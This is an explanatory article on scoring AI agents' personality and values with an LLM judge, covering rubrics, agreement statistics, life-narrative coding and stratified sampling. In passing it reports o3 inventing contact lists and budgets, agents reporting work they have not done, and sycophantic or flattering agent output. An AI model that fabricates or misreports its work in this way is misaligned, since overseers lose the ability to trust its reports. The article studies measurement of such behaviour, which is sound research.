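# Using an LLM judge to score AI agents on personality and values

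## What is being measured, and why a model does the scoring

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools such as a browser, files and a chat channel, so it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. An agent that runs for weeks writes more than anyone can read, including messages to people and other agents, notes to itself, and reports on finished work. One way to describe the personality and values in this text is to give a sample of it to a second language model, called the judge. The judge receives a piece of output and a rubric, which is written instructions that define one quality and describe what each score looks like. It returns a score and usually a sentence of explanation.

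The AI Village is a long-running project in which several agents, each with its own computer, share a group chat and work towards a goal. For one week in 2025 the goal was to take personality tests. AI Digest's *Take a bunch of personality tests!*, a summary that a language model wrote and that carries a warning about inaccuracies, quotes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an agent running on one of Anthropic's models, after a second agent got the same result: "Interesting that Claude Opus 4.1 and I both tested as ENFJ!" (ENFJ is one of the sixteen Myers-Briggs personality types.) A researcher who wanted to score this message for communion might write a rubric of two lines:

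Communion is concern with closeness, care, friendship and belonging, as shown in the text. A message scores 1 if it shows no sign of communion, 3 if it includes a friendly or inclusive remark in passing, and 5 if closeness or care is the point of the message.

A judge might return a 3 because the writer points to something it shares with a teammate but expresses no care or wish for closeness. (The message comes from the Village; the rubric and the score are illustrations.) Another reader could defend a 2, because the message only reports a test result, or a 4, because the agent went out of its way to mention it. Rereading the message won't settle the disagreement, because communion is a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly and that a reader infers from what someone says or does. The score describes the text and doesn't establish whether anything inside the model resembles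 fellow feeling.

That 3 is an output-level score. The average of many such scores is an agent-level score, and it describes the whole agent, which includes the model, its instructions, its memory and those it interacts with. Tekofsky's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* describes agents that write their own memory files. An agent whose file lists dozens of interface errors tends to blame the interface for its next misclick too. The same model with an empty file might seem much more cheerful.

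### Three kinds of evidence

Psychologists have long had the same trouble with people, and they sort the evidence on a personality by where it comes from. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, carry the psychologist David Funder's version of this scheme over to agents. There are self-reports, reports from informants who have watched the individual, and records of what the individual does. (Funder has a fourth kind, life outcomes, meaning the records that someone accumulates in the world.)

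The AI Village offers three kinds of evidence about a model's personality. On a questionnaire, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 89% for conscientiousness and 84% for agreeableness. Tekofsky, an outside observer, described the Claude models as earnest and persistent, and o3, an OpenAI model, as prone to inventing contact lists and budgets. Anyone with the logs could also count how many spreadsheets o3 opened in a week.

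An LLM judge is an informant. It does roughly what Tekofsky did, but it applies a fixed rubric to one message at a time and can do so thousands of times. Zhao and colleagues object that informant ratings of this kind are expensive to scale and catch only the traits that surface in the dialogue at hand. The second objection is strongest when the judge reads a staged interview. It is weaker when the judge reads a sample of the agent's ordinary work, though the judge still can't observe qualities that the work never calls for.

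Counting behaviour also requires interpretation, because somebody has to decide what each act was before counting it. Zhao and colleagues, who drew on a corpus of 345,667 agent trajectories (step-by-step records of runs), had a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, label the steps in their sample by type of action. So a model reads the records in either case, but some labels require more interpretation than others. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had three judge models label 408 trajectories for observable habits, such as whether the agent asks the user a question before answering, and rate the same trajectories for ten human values. Agreement between judges was 0.718 for the habits and 0.383 for the values on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected coefficient where 1 is perfect. The habit labels were also better for identifying which of two models had produced a trajectory, with 92.2% accuracy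 compared with 72.8% for the value ratings and 50% expected from guessing.

This is a reasonable argument for scoring habits rather than values. Song and colleagues add that you can't tell from a high openness score whether an agent will explore several options or commit early to one. But some of what people want to know about an agent isn't a habit. No particular tool call corresponds to caring about a collaborator, so a researcher who wants to study that has to accept a noisier measurement or drop the question.

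LLM judging goes back to 2023, when Lianmin Zheng and colleagues had language models grade chatbots' answers (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*). Researchers first used it mainly as a cheap substitute for human raters of answer quality, and later to score traits and values.

### Why not just ask the agent?

Asking a model about itself takes much less work than reading what it writes, and most research on the personality of language models has relied on questionnaires written for people, usually inventories of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism). The answers depend on how the questionnaire is laid out. When Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LMLPA*, reversed the order of the answer options in a Big Five inventory, the two sets of answers matched with a weighted kappa of only 0.401, where 1 is perfect agreement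 and 0 is chance. The models were GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3, both old by now. The answers also predict behaviour poorly. Song and colleagues asked 14 models how they typically behave on 23 habits, and a model's favourite answer matched its most common actual behaviour on 50.9% of them, against 33.3% for random choice. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between self-reported extraversion and the energetic style that should go with it. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports the same failure across 25 models in scenarios derived from the questionnaire statements themselves, so a loose fit between question and behaviour does not seem to explain it. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote new items about things that chatbots do, and the self-reports still barely tracked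 human ratings of the models' behaviour, which suggests that human vocabulary is not the only cause.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) present evidence on the other side in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They point out that broad traits predict particular acts weakly in people too. They asked 11 models what they intended to do in a specific task, such as a card game with risky choices, and then gave them the task in the same conversation. Across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, these self-reports predicted behaviour with a correlation of about 0.40, close to the figure for people, while Big Five scores predicted almost nothing. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the link broke down for most models, most sharply for sycophancy. A narrow question can therefore predict a narrow act while the answer is still in the conversation, but agents work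 mostly across separate conversations, and this result falls short of describing what an agent is like over a month of notes and messages.

### Counting words and reading for sense

That leaves the agent's own prose to score. Zheng and colleagues found that multiple-choice answers shift with option order, so they switched to open-ended questions. They then needed an AI rater to turn the free-text answers into numbers.

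The older way to score text is to count words. LIWC-22, a dictionary program from psychology, sorts English words into categories (positive tone, social words, certainty and so on) and reports what percentage of a text falls in each. The same text always gets the same result, which is not guaranteed with an LLM judge. LIWC-22 also captures style fairly well. Zhao and colleagues used it to extract 107 linguistic features after removing code and file paths, and 48 of them were stable within tasks, consistent across tasks and different enough between models to count as traits. One cluster, which is at least close to communion, consists of words like *we*, *you*, *please* and *thanks*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored highest on it, and several newer models scored lowest.

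Dictionary counts miss meaning that individual words don't carry. "I redid your contact list so you can start on the invitations" is a considerate message with hardly a warm word in it. How much this matters depends on the quality being measured. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionary counts with human scores for bedtime stories written by language models. Three reviewers compared 50 pairs of stories, each with one story addressed to a daughter and one to a son. For communion, differences in dictionary counts followed the human scores fairly closely, with a rank correlation of 0.67. For agency (the trait, meaning concern with mastery, achievement, status and control), the correlation was 0.25, too low to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. A plausible reason is that stories tend to name affection but show determination through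 action. For example, a story can describe a heroine rebuilding a bridge plank by plank without using any word from an agency dictionary.

Counts can even correlate negatively with the trait they are meant to measure. Contreras counted refusal phrases in chatbot answers and found that human raters tended to judge the models with more of them as less guarded, with a correlation of −0.42.

A judge can at least take context into account, which is the case for using one, but that doesn't mean it reads as people do. On the same bedtime stories, a judge that Muthukumarana and colleagues list as "GPT Astra-6" agreed with the reviewers at a weighted kappa of only 0.18 to 0.36, depending on the quality, while the reviewers agreed well among themselves (0.76 to 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, another coefficient where 1 is perfect). A correlation and a kappa measure different things, so these figures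 don't show that the dictionary did better than the judge on communion.

### Reliability, validity and the agreement statistics

Reliability is how consistent scores are when the same rater or another one scores the same thing again. A judge that gives a message 2 today and 5 tomorrow is unreliable on that message. Validity is how well a score reflects the construct it is named after. A judge that awarded one point of "communion" per exclamation mark would be reliable but not valid. It would give a curt message with four exclamation marks a 4 every time, even if human readers put it at 1. The AI Village produced a more extreme example when o3 answered "Neutral" to every question on its personality tests. The resulting profile would repeat perfectly, but it contains little, if any, information about o3.

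Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). The usual form, Pearson's *r*, uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's ρ uses their rank order. Neither measures whether the scores are equal. If one judge gives three messages 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, even though the second judge scored every message two points higher.

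Weighted kappa does take notice. It measures agreement between two raters on an ordered scale, beyond what chance would produce, and large disagreements cost more than small ones:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed distance ÷ average distance expected by chance)

The chance distance is the average gap between scores when every score from one rater is paired with every score from the other. If rater A gives four messages 1, 1, 3, 3 and rater B gives them 1, 2, 3, 3, the observed distance averages 0.25 and the chance distance is 1, so kappa is 0.75. If B's second score were 3, two points from A's instead of one, kappa would be 0.50. The scores from the two judges in the previous paragraph correlate perfectly, but their observed and chance distances both equal 2, so kappa is 0. Correlation may be enough if the aim is only to rank agents, but not if a 4 is supposed to mean the same thing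 from either judge.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored:

ICC = variance between things ÷ (variance between things + variance within them)

If the variance between messages is 3 and the variance across repeated scores of the same message is 1, the ICC is 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 0.75. If the same judge, with the same scoring variance, scores messages that are nearly alike (variance 0.25), the ICC falls to 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1), or 0.20. A low ICC can therefore mean that the judge is inconsistent or only that the messages are similar.

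The ICC can also be calculated with agents as the things scored and each agent's outputs as the repeats. Zhao and colleagues did this and kept features with an ICC as low as 0.10. At that level, the score for a single message is nearly useless, but average scores can still separate agents, because the mean of 100 independent outputs per agent has a reliability of about 0.92.

All of these statistics compare one set of scores with another, and whether they bear on validity depends on where the second set comes from. The most persuasive comparison is with measures taken from outside the text. *Assessing personality using zero shot generative AI scoring* (2026) reports that trait scores language models assigned to people's own narratives predicted the writers' daily behaviour and mental health. Agents have no comparable daily lives to check scores against, so human readers usually have to serve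 as the standard.

Agreement between two judges does not show that their scores are correct. In an invented example, two judges score four messages from agents. The first two are routine status reports that end with the same stock line about an amazing team. The other two are flat, practical notes in which an agent takes over a job that a colleague has failed at three times. Both judges respond to the vocabulary and give 5, 5, 1, 1, so their correlation and weighted kappa are both 1. People who have read the surrounding log, and have seen the stock line forty times, give 2, 1, 4, 5, which has a correlation of about −0.95 with either judge's scores. Adding a third judge with the same weakness would only make the panel look more reliable. Contreras makes the general point that comparing the judges on a panel exposes the errors on which they differ but not a bias they share.

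## Turning communion, meaning-making and values into a rubric

If a rubric defines communion only as concern with closeness and belonging, a judge can give full marks to a stock line about an amazing team and still be applying the rubric correctly. Psychologists who score people's life stories had the same problem long before language models existed, and dealt with it by writing coding manuals that specify what counts.

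### What human coders look for

Dan McAdams, a psychologist who treats the stories people tell about their own lives as part of their personality, wrote the most relevant manual. *Agency and Communion in Brief Entire Life Narratives Across the Life Span* (Kemper, Martin and colleagues, 2024) lists the manual's four subthemes for agency and four for communion. Agency covers self-mastery, status or victory, achievement or responsibility, and empowerment, which McAdams defines as gaining strength from a tie to someone or something larger than oneself. Communion covers love or friendship, dialogue, caring or help, and unity or togetherness. McAdams counts only conversation that people have for its own sake as dialogue.

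Coders take a story one segment at a time, usually a single event, and count the subthemes in it. Each segment gets a score from 0 to 4 for agency and another for communion. The scores measure breadth, so nursing a stranger for a year and carrying a stranger's shopping could both get a 1 for communion, because both contain caring or help.

A subtheme counts only if the protagonist gets what they were after. For example, the self-mastery code requires someone who strives "successfully" to master or perfect the self. A person who longs for friends and finds none therefore gets 0 for communion, the same as a person who describes repairing a carburettor. Jonathan Adler and colleagues separated fulfilled from unfulfilled motives in a study of personality disorders, and Kemper and colleagues later wrote an unfulfilled version of each of McAdams's eight codes. Kemper and colleagues applied both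 sets to 561 short life narratives from 172 people, whom they interviewed up to four times over 12 years. Coders found about 17 instances of fulfilled communion and 6 of unfulfilled communion per 100 segments.

The friendship and loneliness codes correlated at 0.26. People who told of more friendship also told of slightly more loneliness, so the codes are not opposite ends of one scale. One participant, whom Kemper and colleagues call Yasemin, described being bullied after her family moved to Germany and later making friends at a new school. Separate codes capture both parts of her story. *Narratives About COVID Challenges in Mexican American Couples* (Reischer, Fivecoat and colleagues, 2026) used a single communion scale from −2 to 2. On such a scale, a story like Yasemin's could score near the middle, close to a story with no relationships in it.

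Meaning-making varies in depth, so coders rate it on a scale instead of counting instances. Reischer and colleagues used a scale from Kate McLean and Michael Pratt that runs from 0, for no meaning, to 3, for insight. A lesson usually falls between the two. Suppose an agent writes a note to itself after a failed upload. "The upload failed twice and then worked" only reports what happened, so it has no meaning in this sense. "Compress large files before uploading" is a lesson, because it gives a rule for similar occasions. "I blame the interface first, so I miss my own mistakes" is an insight, because it describes the agent itself as well as the upload. The scale measures the depth of the meaning, not whether it is true, and an agent that writes such an insight may still go on blaming the interface.

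Trained people agree fairly well on these qualities. Reischer and colleagues had 116 spouses write about the hardest thing their marriage had faced during the COVID-19 lockdown. An expert trained four novice coders, and two of them independently scored each theme. The intraclass correlations were 0.70 for the trait of agency, 0.76 for communion and 0.84 for meaning-making. By the definition given earlier, the communion figure means that about a quarter of the variation in scores came from something other than differences between the stories. The meaning-making figure was higher partly because the survey asked people directly what meaning they made of the challenge.

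Kemper and colleagues report higher agreement, with kappas between 0.86 and 1.00 for the communion subthemes. It probably helped that their coders made smaller decisions, such as whether a particular subtheme appears in a particular segment. But some of these subthemes are so rare that agreement on them is weak evidence of reliability. In a later check on 12 narratives, for example, coders used the dialogue code once. Yes-or-no questions don't guarantee high agreement either. The lowest figure Reischer and colleagues report, an adjusted kappa of 0.54, is for a yes-or-no code for whether the writer plays down a problem by appealing to general good feeling about the marriage.

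### When the author is an agent

These manuals were written for coding life stories. Kemper and colleagues, for example, gave people 15 to 20 minutes to explain how they had become who they were. An agent's message to a colleague is seldom a story, and is often an act in itself. If an agent writes "I've moved your rows to a new sheet", a coder won't find a protagonist who experiences closeness, though the message may well be a kindness to its reader. The rubric's writer therefore has to decide whether to score the care a text describes, the care it carries out, or both. The rule about fulfilled needs also has to be dropped or changed, because a judge can't tell from a message whether an agent has needs to fulfil.

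Stock politeness is a more practical problem, because many chat models thank, praise and encourage by default, and a generous reader of McAdams's list could find unity or togetherness in every "Great work, team!" The dialogue code is too broad if it covers any exchange between agents, since every message in a group chat would then earn it. Limiting it to talk for its own sake would exclude almost every message, because agents mostly talk to get work done.

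Scores also depend on the persona that a developer writes into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff et al., 2025) gave five models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, five personas each: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. The 25 combinations judged one another's answers for kindness. Differences between models accounted for 21% of the variance in the scores. The other 79% came from the personas, including any tendency of a persona to affect one model more than another. An agent's score includes the effect of its instructions, so it can be read as a fact about the underlying model only if the instructions were the same throughout. Instructions can affect meaning-making scores too. If one agent is instructed to end each session with a list of lessons learned and another isn't, the first will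 look more reflective whatever model it runs on.

Much of what an agent writes gives it no chance to show any of these qualities. A judge that has to return a number from 1 to 5 will probably give "Downloaded 14 files" a 1, even though the message isn't cold. The agent's average will then depend on how much routine logging it does. For example, one agent might write 20 chat messages that deserve a 4 and 80 log lines, while another writes 80 chat messages that deserve a 3 and 20 log lines. If log lines count as 1, the first agent averages 1.6 and the second 2.6. If the judge can mark log lines "not applicable" and leave them out, the averages are 4 and 3, so the first agent ranks higher instead.

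"Low" should therefore mean that an occasion arose and the agent let it pass, for example by answering a colleague's plea for help with "Noted." "Not applicable" means that no occasion arose. Kemper and colleagues didn't need this distinction and divided by all the segments in a narrative, including those with no theme. This makes sense for a life story because the narrator chooses what to include, so leaving out friends is informative, which it wouldn't be in a file listing.

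A judge can also use "not applicable" to avoid hard cases, so human labellers need the same option, and someone has to check agreement on it separately. An average over the remaining messages measures only how the agent behaves when it has occasion to show the trait. It should appear next to the share of messages that the judge could score, which is 20% for the first agent in the example and 80% for the second.

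### Anchored scales, checklists and comparisons

A rubric can have the judge pick a point on a described scale, make a series of small decisions about what the agent did, or choose between two outputs. Recent work includes a well-documented example of each.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, used a five-point scale to score models that play a particular user. They asked each simulated user 18 open questions about concrete behaviour, three for each of six narrow personality traits. For each answer, the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, received the question, the answer, the trait's name, the direction of the scale and an anchor for each score, describing what that score looks like. On one assertiveness question, a 1 describes someone who almost never states a view and follows others, a 3 someone who states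 a view and then leaves the matter to others, and a 5 someone who presses the view and holds to it under disagreement.

The judge had to analyse the answer briefly, pick the anchor that fitted best and copy out three to five passages as evidence. It could score to one decimal place, and the final score was the average of three separate calls. To prevent predictable mistakes, Zhang and colleagues also told the judge to ignore length and vivid writing, to keep any answer that matched only the low anchors at 1 or 2, and to look for shortcomings before giving a fairly high score.

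Most of this carries over to agents' messages. The quotations are useful because a simple program can check that the quoted words occur in the message, though only a reader can tell whether they justify the score. Three to five quotations are too many for a two-line chat message, and a judge that must find five will pad the list with weak ones. The anchors deserve the most effort, since two readers can agree much more easily on whether a message "states a view and then leaves it to others" than on whether it is "moderately assertive".

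Anchors don't guarantee that a 4 means the same thing everywhere. For simulated users built from real chatbot conversations in the WildChat collection, judged respectfulness correlated at 0.79 with the simulated users' own questionnaire answers. Lin's concordance coefficient, which like weighted kappa penalises differences in level, was 0.43. Zhang and colleagues attribute such gaps to shifted averages and compressed scales. The questionnaires may be partly at fault, but it is still safer to claim that one agent scored higher than another than to claim that an agent is "a 4". The rankings have some outside support. On 75 famous people and fictional characters, the judged scores correlated at 0.52 on average with personality votes from an online community, compared with 0.57 for multiple-choice scenarios that needed no judge. Those votes were crude, and they concerned the characters rather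 than the answers the judge had read.

A judge can apply an anchored scale to one message on its own. This makes the scale useful for text that researchers find rather than elicit, where no two agents faced quite the same situation.

Values are harder to put on such a scale, because most agents will express approval of most values. Agents differ in what they do when two values conflict. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng et al., 2026) contains 4,335 tasks built around such conflicts, each in a simulated environment with working tools. The task description is a dry work instruction that mentions neither value. Each side of the conflict has a reference trajectory with checkpoints, which are actions expected from an agent that favors that value. A language model turned the checkpoints into checklist items, and psychologists proofread all 4,335 checklists. They repaired or rewrote 373, about one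 in twelve, which suggests that researchers who let a model draft a rubric should budget time for corrections.

Each item has a weight from 1 to 5 and three described scores: 0 for no support, 1 for partial support and 2 for clear support. Dong and colleagues told the judge to trust changes in the environment and tool outputs most, then the tool calls, and the agent's stated reasoning least. Keywords alone were to count as weak evidence. The score for one value in one task is

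value score = 10 × (sum of weight × item score) ÷ (2 × sum of weights)

so that an agent with 2 on every item gets 10. Suppose a task sets care for a colleague against finishing first. If the three care items have weights 3, 2 and 1 and the agent scores 2, 1 and 0 on them, its care score is 10 × 8 ÷ 12, or 6.7. If it scores 1 and 0 on two achievement items of weight 3, its achievement score is 2.5, and in this task it put care first. The judge scores the two sides independently, so an agent can also do well on both or on neither.

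To test the judge, Dong and colleagues had three psychologists score 100 trajectories with the same checklists, without seeing the judge's scores. Across 1,080 items, the judge's score matched the human score exactly 91.8% of the time. This high figure includes agreement by chance, which depends on how often each score occurs. If 0, 1 and 2 were equally common, 91.8% would correspond to an unweighted kappa of about 0.88. If one score made up 90% of the items and the others 5% each, kappa would be about 0.56. The lower kappa is unlikely because the judge's total value scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the psychologists'.

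The psychologists' own reliability was 0.86, but that is for the average of three people's ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula gives about 0.67 for one psychologist, so individual experts still disagreed a good deal even with a detailed checklist.

When the judge and the psychologists differed, most often the psychologists gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2. Dong and colleagues interpret this as the judge occasionally giving too much credit to acts that only partly met the criterion. The instructions may have contributed, because the psychologists' scoring sheet had a rule to give the lower defensible score when the evidence was ambiguous, and the judge's prompt has no such rule. Adding it to the prompt would be an easy way to test this.

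Agreement on the items shows that the judge can apply a checklist, but not that the checklist captures the value. Dong and colleagues tested this separately by having six psychologists read 240 reference trajectories without labels. The majority matched 95% of them to the intended value, but these trajectories were written to express one side clearly, and real ones are less clear. The name of a value is also a poor guide to what its items measure. Averaged over 14 models, the scores out of 10 were 6.84 for concern for others, 6.35 for care and 5.23 for benevolence. Each score comes from a different inventory of values with its own tasks and items, so the differences don't show that agents hold one of these values more strongly than another.

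A checklist can support statements such as "the agent warned the customer before cancelling the order" or "it put loyalty ahead of fairness in this task". But whoever writes it has to foresee the relevant acts. Items written for one task won't fit the next, and to score a month of unplanned messages, a researcher has to use general items, such as whether the agent answered a direct request for help.

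EigenBench compares answers in pairs instead of giving them numerical ratings. Chang and colleagues gave two models the same prompt, usually a question from the forum AskReddit, and asked a third model which answer was better on a list of criteria. The list for "universal kindness" includes compassion and whether an answer shows "genuine caring or performative concern". The judge wrote a separate reflection on each answer, then chose the better one or declared a tie on each criterion. Chang and colleagues gave the judge every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if it chose a different answer each time.

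They then estimated a strength for each model from the wins, losses and ties. If one judge assigns answers from models A and B the strengths *a* and *b*, and λ is that judge's readiness to call a tie, the chances are

A wins : tie : B wins = *a* : λ√(*ab*) : *b*

With *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and λ = 1, the ratio is 4 : 2 : 1, so A wins 57% of comparisons, B wins 14% and the rest are ties. Each judge has its own strengths for the models, because judges may understand kindness differently. To combine them, Chang and colleagues gave more weight to the judges that the others rated as kind. The result is a share of trust *t* for each of the *N* models, which they put on the scale that chess players use:

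score = 1500 + 400 × log₁₀(*N* × *t*)

A model with an average share gets 1500, and one with twice the average gets about 1620. The models would all get 1500 if they were equally kind or equally callous, so pairwise scores can rank agents in one pool but can't show whether any of them is high in communion.

The weighting assumes that a model which behaves kindly is a better judge of kindness, which is debatable. If most of the models in a pool mistake flattery for kindness, the flatterers gain influence as judges. Both replies in a pair also need to answer the same prompt. If one agent is answering a worried colleague and the other is announcing a finished spreadsheet, the judge's preference reflects the situation as much as the agent. Comparisons are most useful for distinctions that are hard to describe in anchors, because a reader can often tell which of two replies sounds more sincere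 without being able to say what a sincerity score of 3 looks like.

None of these designs has a "not applicable" score for a single item or answer. Zhang and colleagues mostly avoided the need for one by asking questions that call for the behaviour and by dropping traits that rarely surface in chat, such as sensitivity to art. In EigenBench, a tie can mean that both answers were kind or that the prompt didn't call for kindness. Agent-ValueBench has labels for a checklist that can't be scored and for a trajectory with too little evidence overall, but the judge must still score each item 0, 1 or 2, even if the relevant choice never came up. Unlike ordinary agent messages, its tasks are designed to raise these choices, and in a check of 1,200 completed runs they did so for about 89% of the checkpoints on average.

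### A short rubric for communion

An anchored scale with a "not applicable" option is the best of these formats for messages that agents wrote while working. The scale below borrows the quoted evidence from Zhang and colleagues and the preference for acts over words from Dong and colleagues. The judge would receive the message, the few messages before it and any accompanying tool log.

| Score | What the message looks like |
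|---|---|
| Not applicable | Nothing in the message or the situation gives an occasion for closeness or care, as in a file listing or an automatic log. |
| 1 | There is an occasion, such as a request for help, and the writer ignores it or is hostile. |
| 2 | The writer is polite or warm in general terms. The words would fit any recipient. |
| 3 | The writer shows attention to a particular person or agent and to something specific about their situation. |
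| 4 | The writer acts on that attention, for example by giving help that its own task did not require. |
| 5 | The writer does what a 4 describes and gives something up to do it, such as time, credit or progress on its own work. |

*Quote the words that decided the score. Ignore length and enthusiasm. If the tool log contradicts the message, go by the log.*

Suppose an agent compiling an invitation list reports that its upload has failed for the third time and asks for help. One colleague replies, "Amazing effort, everyone! I'm so grateful to be on this journey with such a wonderful team. Onwards!" Another replies, "Your sheet was locked. I copied all 212 rows into a new one and checked them. My report will be a day late."

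The warm reply gets a 2. A request for help counts as an occasion, so the score can't be "not applicable", and the writer isn't hostile. But the reply doesn't mention the upload or the agent that asked, and it could have been posted in any channel on any day. A strict judge could argue for a 1 because the writer ignored the request. The anchors for 1 and 2 overlap here, and a trial on a few dozen real messages would expose more such cases. The practical reply gets a 5 because the writer found the fault, did the work and accepted a delay to its own report.

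Other scoring rules would treat these two messages differently. Under the two-line rubric in the previous section, the warm reply could get a 5, since it appears to be entirely about closeness. A coder who counted McAdams's subthemes might find two in the warm reply (love/friendship and unity/togetherness) and one in the practical reply (caring/help), so the warm reply would score higher. A checklist with one item for answering the request and another for doing any of the work would give the warm reply no points. A judge comparing the two replies for genuine care would presumably choose the practical one, but that choice wouldn't show that the warm reply had little genuine care.

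A psychologist could fairly object that this rubric measures helpfulness more than communion. In the life narratives that Kemper and colleagues coded, love or friendship came up more than six times as often as caring or help. Yet an agent that writes "I've missed working with you. How did the handover go?" can score at most 3, because it hasn't done anything. The rubric deliberately favours action because an agent can easily produce warm words, but this changes what the score means. Scoring expressed closeness and practical help separately would avoid the trade-off, but it would require writing and testing a second rubric.

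The score of 5 also depends on whether the 212 rows are real, because agents sometimes report work they haven't done. The practical reply is considerate only if the new sheet exists. A judge that reads the message without the log can score only what the agent claims to have done for its colleague, and the researcher should describe the score that way.

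## Choosing which outputs to score

Even a good rubric gives a misleading picture of an agent if the judge reads the wrong outputs. In an invented example, a researcher wants to compare 12 agents on communion, and each has written 2,000 outputs over a month. To save money, the researcher will score only 120 from each. One agent wrote 1,400 task messages (status reports, file listings, summaries of tool results), 400 chat messages and 200 notes to its own memory.

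A simple random sample gives every output the same chance of selection. Its average score is right over many samples, but 70% of this agent's log is task text. A sample of 120 would have about 84 task messages, most scoring near 1, and only about 24 chats and 12 notes. These counts also vary by chance, so one sample might include 32 chats and another 16, and the first would make the same agent look warmer.

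Stratified sampling removes this source of luck. The researcher divides the log into groups, called strata, takes a random sample from each, and weights each stratum's results by its share of the log.

### What to divide by

Strata help most when the trait varies between them but is similar across the outputs within each one. It is usually best to stratify first by kind of output, because an agent has more opportunity to show warmth in a chat than in a file listing. The task can matter too, because an agent planning a party has more reason to ask how people are than one repairing a database.

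The period the outputs come from matters because an agent's memory, instructions or underlying model can change within a month. If the model changed in the third week, separate averages for before and after the change are better than a single one.

The conversation partner can also make a large difference. *Interaction Theater* (Shekkizhar and Earle, 2026) studied Moltbook, a social platform whose members are all AI agents. Only 5% of comments replied to another comment, and the rest responded directly to a post. Of the replies, 27% shared no content words with the text they answered, compared with 56% of the comments on posts. Shekkizhar and Earle acknowledge that the agents that write replies may simply be more capable. Either way, a simple random sample of 120 comments would include about six replies, which is too few to describe replies in general.

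A researcher can't use every division at once. Three kinds of output, four tasks, four weeks and three types of partner make 144 strata, more than the 120 outputs in the sample. Each stratum needs at least one scored output to be represented and at least two to estimate its spread. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tried different numbers of strata when they estimated a model's accuracy on 3,000 exam questions from small samples. With two strata, the mean squared error was 88.5% of the error from simple random sampling. It was 83.7% with five strata and 85.5% with eight.

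The researcher can stratify the example agent's outputs by kind. Within each kind, they can sort the outputs by date and take them at regular intervals from a random starting point, which spreads the sample over the month without adding more strata.

### The weighted mean and its standard error

Each stratum has a weight *W*, its share of all the outputs. If *n* is the number of outputs scored in a stratum and *s* is the standard deviation of their scores, then

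weighted mean = sum of (*W* × stratum mean)

standard error = √(sum of (*W*² × *s*² ÷ *n*))

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true average. It shrinks as *n* grows, and a stratum contributes more to it if the stratum is large or its scores vary a lot.

There are two standard ways to divide a fixed total among the strata. Proportional allocation assigns outputs to each stratum in proportion to *W*. Neyman allocation uses *W* × *s* instead, so strata whose scores are harder to predict get more of the sample. For a given total, it produces the smallest possible standard error. In the example, it works out as follows.

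| Kind of output | Number | *W* | Mean | *s* | *W* × *s* | Outputs to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task message | 1,400 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 56 |
| Chat | 400 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 40 |
| Memory note | 200 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 24 |

The weighted mean is 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 3.0 + 0.1 × 2.5, or 1.69. The standard error is √(0.28² ÷ 56 + 0.20² ÷ 40 + 0.12² ÷ 24), or 0.055.

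For a simple random sample of 120 outputs, the standard error would be 0.093. The variance of all 2,000 scores is 1.03, of which 0.46 comes from differences within each kind of output and 0.58 from differences between the kinds (the parts sum to 1.04 because of rounding). Both parts contribute to the error of a simple random sample, but stratification removes the second because the researcher fixes the number of outputs of each kind. A simple random sample would need about 344 outputs to be as precise as the stratified sample of 120.

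| Plan for 120 outputs | Task | Chat | Notes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 84 | about 24 | about 12 | 0.093 |
| Proportional | 84 | 24 | 12 | 0.062 |
| Equal | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0.058 |
| Neyman | 56 | 40 | 24 | 0.055 |

Most of the improvement comes from using strata at all. It depends on the large gap between the means for chats and task messages, and real strata may be less distinct. Liu and colleagues grouped exam questions by how much a smaller model's answers to each one varied in meaning. Proportional allocation reduced the mean squared error only to 91.4% of its value under simple random sampling, compared with 44% in the invented example. They used questions with known answers because errors in scoring open-ended text would have made the comparison less clear, so their result doesn't show how much a researcher would gain with judge scores.

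Neyman allocation requires each stratum's standard deviation before scoring begins. A researcher can estimate these from a pilot of perhaps 20 outputs per stratum. Liu and colleagues used the smaller model's consistency as a stand-in, which did almost as well as knowing the true values (83.7% compared with 82.8%). A poor guess makes the estimate less precise, but Liu and colleagues prove that the weighted mean is unbiased for any strata and any allocation, as long as the researcher randomly chooses at least one output from every stratum.

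The best allocation for one trait may be poor for another. Meaning-making probably varies most in the memory notes, where an agent has reason to draw lessons, and hardly at all in file listings. A researcher who scores the same outputs for several traits might prefer the equal split, which loses little precision on communion here and includes 40 notes instead of 24.

If two agents' scores each have a standard error of 0.055, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.078, so it must exceed roughly 0.15 to be distinguishable from noise at the usual 95% level. Twelve agents make 66 pairs, and about three of those pairs would pass that test by chance even if the agents were all identical.

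These limits assume that the estimates follow a bell curve. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this for large samples, but the assumption is doubtful for small ones. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such intervals for fewer than a few hundred data points. An average over 24 memory notes therefore needs a more cautious interval than the formula gives.

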